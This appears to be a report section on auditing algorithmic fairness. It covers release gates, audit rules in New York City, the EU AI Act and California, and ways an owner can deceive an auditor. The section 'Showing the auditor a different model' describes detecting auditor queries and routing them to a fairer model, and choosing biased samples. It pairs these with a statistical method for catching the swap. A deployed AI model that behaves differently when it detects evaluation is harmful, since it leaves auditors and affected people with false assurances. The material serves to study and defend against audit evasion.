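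The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. The case for automating measurement is strong, because a computer will calculate the same gap on every release and a tired engineer won't. But the objection is also strong when it concerns the choice of target and harm, which a passing test can't settle. A team can automate the measurement and still require a person to answer a few written questions whenever the target, the groups or the use of the model changes. It can also have people review a random sample of models that passed, because they won't discover that the test is measuring the wrong thing if they only look at failures.

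### Showing the auditor a different model

An internal check can't replace an independent audit, because the organisation controls the test and has a stake in the result. But an independent audit is useful only if the auditor examines the deployed model.

The owner of a model can cheat an audit by recognising the auditor's queries and sending them to a fairer model. The queries may be recognisable because they come from a known account or all arrive on one afternoon. Volkswagen cheated emissions tests in a similar way, using software in its diesel cars that detected a test and reduced pollution while it lasted.

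A selective sample can have the same effect. Suppose the bank approved 500 of 1,000 applicants in group 1 and 300 of 1,000 in group 2, a DPD of 0.20. It gives the auditor 200 records from each group, chosen so that 100 in each are approvals. Every record is genuine, yet the auditor measures a DPD of 0. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2020) showed how to choose such a sample so that it closely resembles the full data, which makes the fraud hard to detect.

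Choosing queries carefully may not protect an audit from manipulation. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues consider an owner who can change the model as long as its answers to the auditor's queries stay the same. They prove that if the owner's models are flexible enough to fit any data, no strategy for choosing queries beats random sampling for estimating demographic parity.

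An auditor can, however, compare the audited model with decisions that real people received. Suppose the bank shows the auditor a model with a DPD of 0 while using one with a DPD of 0.20. Let a be the share of group 1 for whom the two models decide differently, and b the same share for group 2. Switching models can change the gap by at most a + b, so

a + b ≥ 0.20

If the auditor recruits n random applicants from each group and submits their details to the audited model, the chance that every decision matches the one the person received is

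((1 − a) × (1 − b))ⁿ ≤ 0.9²ⁿ

With 15 people from each group, this is about 4%, so the auditor has at least a 96% chance of finding a mismatch. If the bank hides only 0.03 of the gap, the auditor needs about 100 people from each group to have a 95% chance of finding one.

The auditor has to find these people without the bank's help, so that the bank can't choose them. A mismatch doesn't prove fraud, because the bank may have updated the model since the decision, or a loan officer may have overruled the model's output. Stored hashes and a log of model versions help the auditor tell these explanations apart. In the Meta case, Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied, so it could not have run a comparison like this on real users.

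### New York City's annual audit

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the best-known law that requires a bias audit. It applies when an employer or employment agency uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city. An independent auditor must have audited the tool within the past year, and the employer has to publish a summary of the audit and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The auditor can't have helped develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor.

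The city's rules require the auditor to calculate each group's disparate impact ratio against the most selected group, for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why.

The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it may still face a discrimination claim. The rules also let employers rely in some cases on an audit that combines data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues found that this kind of pooling can hide large gaps at individual employers.

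Few employers seem to have published audits. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it. The rules define substantial assistance narrowly, for example as giving the tool's output more weight than any other criterion. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and outsiders can't easily check.

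Enforcement has been weak too. New York City's consumer and worker protection department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance with the law. In a December 2025 audit of the department's enforcement, the New York State Comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. A provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and mitigate them. It doesn't specify which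 fairness metric to use or how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their life. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is too short for some fairness checks. A lender that learns only after a year whether borrowers repay would have to keep its logs at least that long to calculate error rates.

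Article 72 requires the provider to have a post-market monitoring system, and to actively collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance for as long as it is in use. This monitoring is meant to check that the AI system still complies with the Act's requirements, including those on data and bias, but the Act doesn't explicitly require the provider to calculate the gap between groups every week.

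Measuring bias by ethnicity, religion or health requires data that the GDPR specially protects. The AI Act makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, who may process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, not pass it to others, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. A company that wants to monitor gaps between ethnic groups for years will therefore have to explain why it still needs the data. Sex and age are not on the GDPR's special list, so ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

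Under the EU AI Act, most providers of systems for hiring, credit or benefits may assess their own compliance without an outside body. The Act as passed in 2024 had the high-risk duties start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

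Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting one on managing bias, prEN 18283. If the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A draft has no such effect, so for now providers have to justify their own choice of metrics and limits.

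### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two laws that regulate auditors but don't require anyone to commission an audit. SB 813 covers "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for recognising these auditors and the procedures for suspending them. The auditors may charge the company they assess market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

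AB 1405 covers AI auditors more widely. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors can't seek a job with the company during the audit, or take on an audit if a financial or other tie would probably impair their independence. An earlier version would have barred them from working for the company for 12 months afterwards, but the summary of the final law mentions only the period of the audit. State-licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules under certain conditions.

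Both laws define a covered audit as one that assesses internal controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A fairness audit might count if it assesses controls that a lender needs to comply with state discrimination law, but a voluntary comparison of error rates might not. SB 813 defines an AI auditor as someone who works on behalf of a third party, so a company's own staff running a release gate don't seem to qualify.

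The final law gives developers less incentive to commission an audit than the original bill did. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version would have presumed, in lawsuits over injury or property damage, that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence in a case about harm but doesn't decide it. This removes the danger that a company could use a narrow audit to shield itself from liability.

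Under SB 813, the agency is to consider how auditors assess systems "in operation", but the law contains no procedure for confirming that the audited model is the one in use. Recognised organisations must report each year on their methods and on changes in their funding, though they don't have to publish what they found at any company.

The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes it as a voluntary framework and the first law of its kind in the nation. *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, lists California as the third state with a framework for independent verification, after Connecticut and Virginia. OpenAI supported both bills, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared that California would add its own auditing regime while national and international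 standards were still developing.

Mandatory audits may follow. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". California already requires independent audits of companion chatbots under a separate 2026 law, but those audits cover children's safety, not differences between groups.

### Continuous monitoring or periodic audits

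| Law | How often | Outside auditor | Largest gap allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | An audit from the past year | Required | None set |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Continuous logging and monitoring, once the duties apply | Usually not required | None set |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | No audit required | Must register from 2029 to conduct a covered audit | None set |

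Only the EU's law requires monitoring throughout a system's use, mostly by the provider. New York City requires an audit by an outsider, but only once a year. If a vendor updates its hiring model every month, an annual audit may test only one of 12 versions, and a gap that opens the day after the audit can go unreported for almost a year. A company that operates under both laws could use its continuous logs as data for the annual audit if the auditor can check them against the decisions candidates received.
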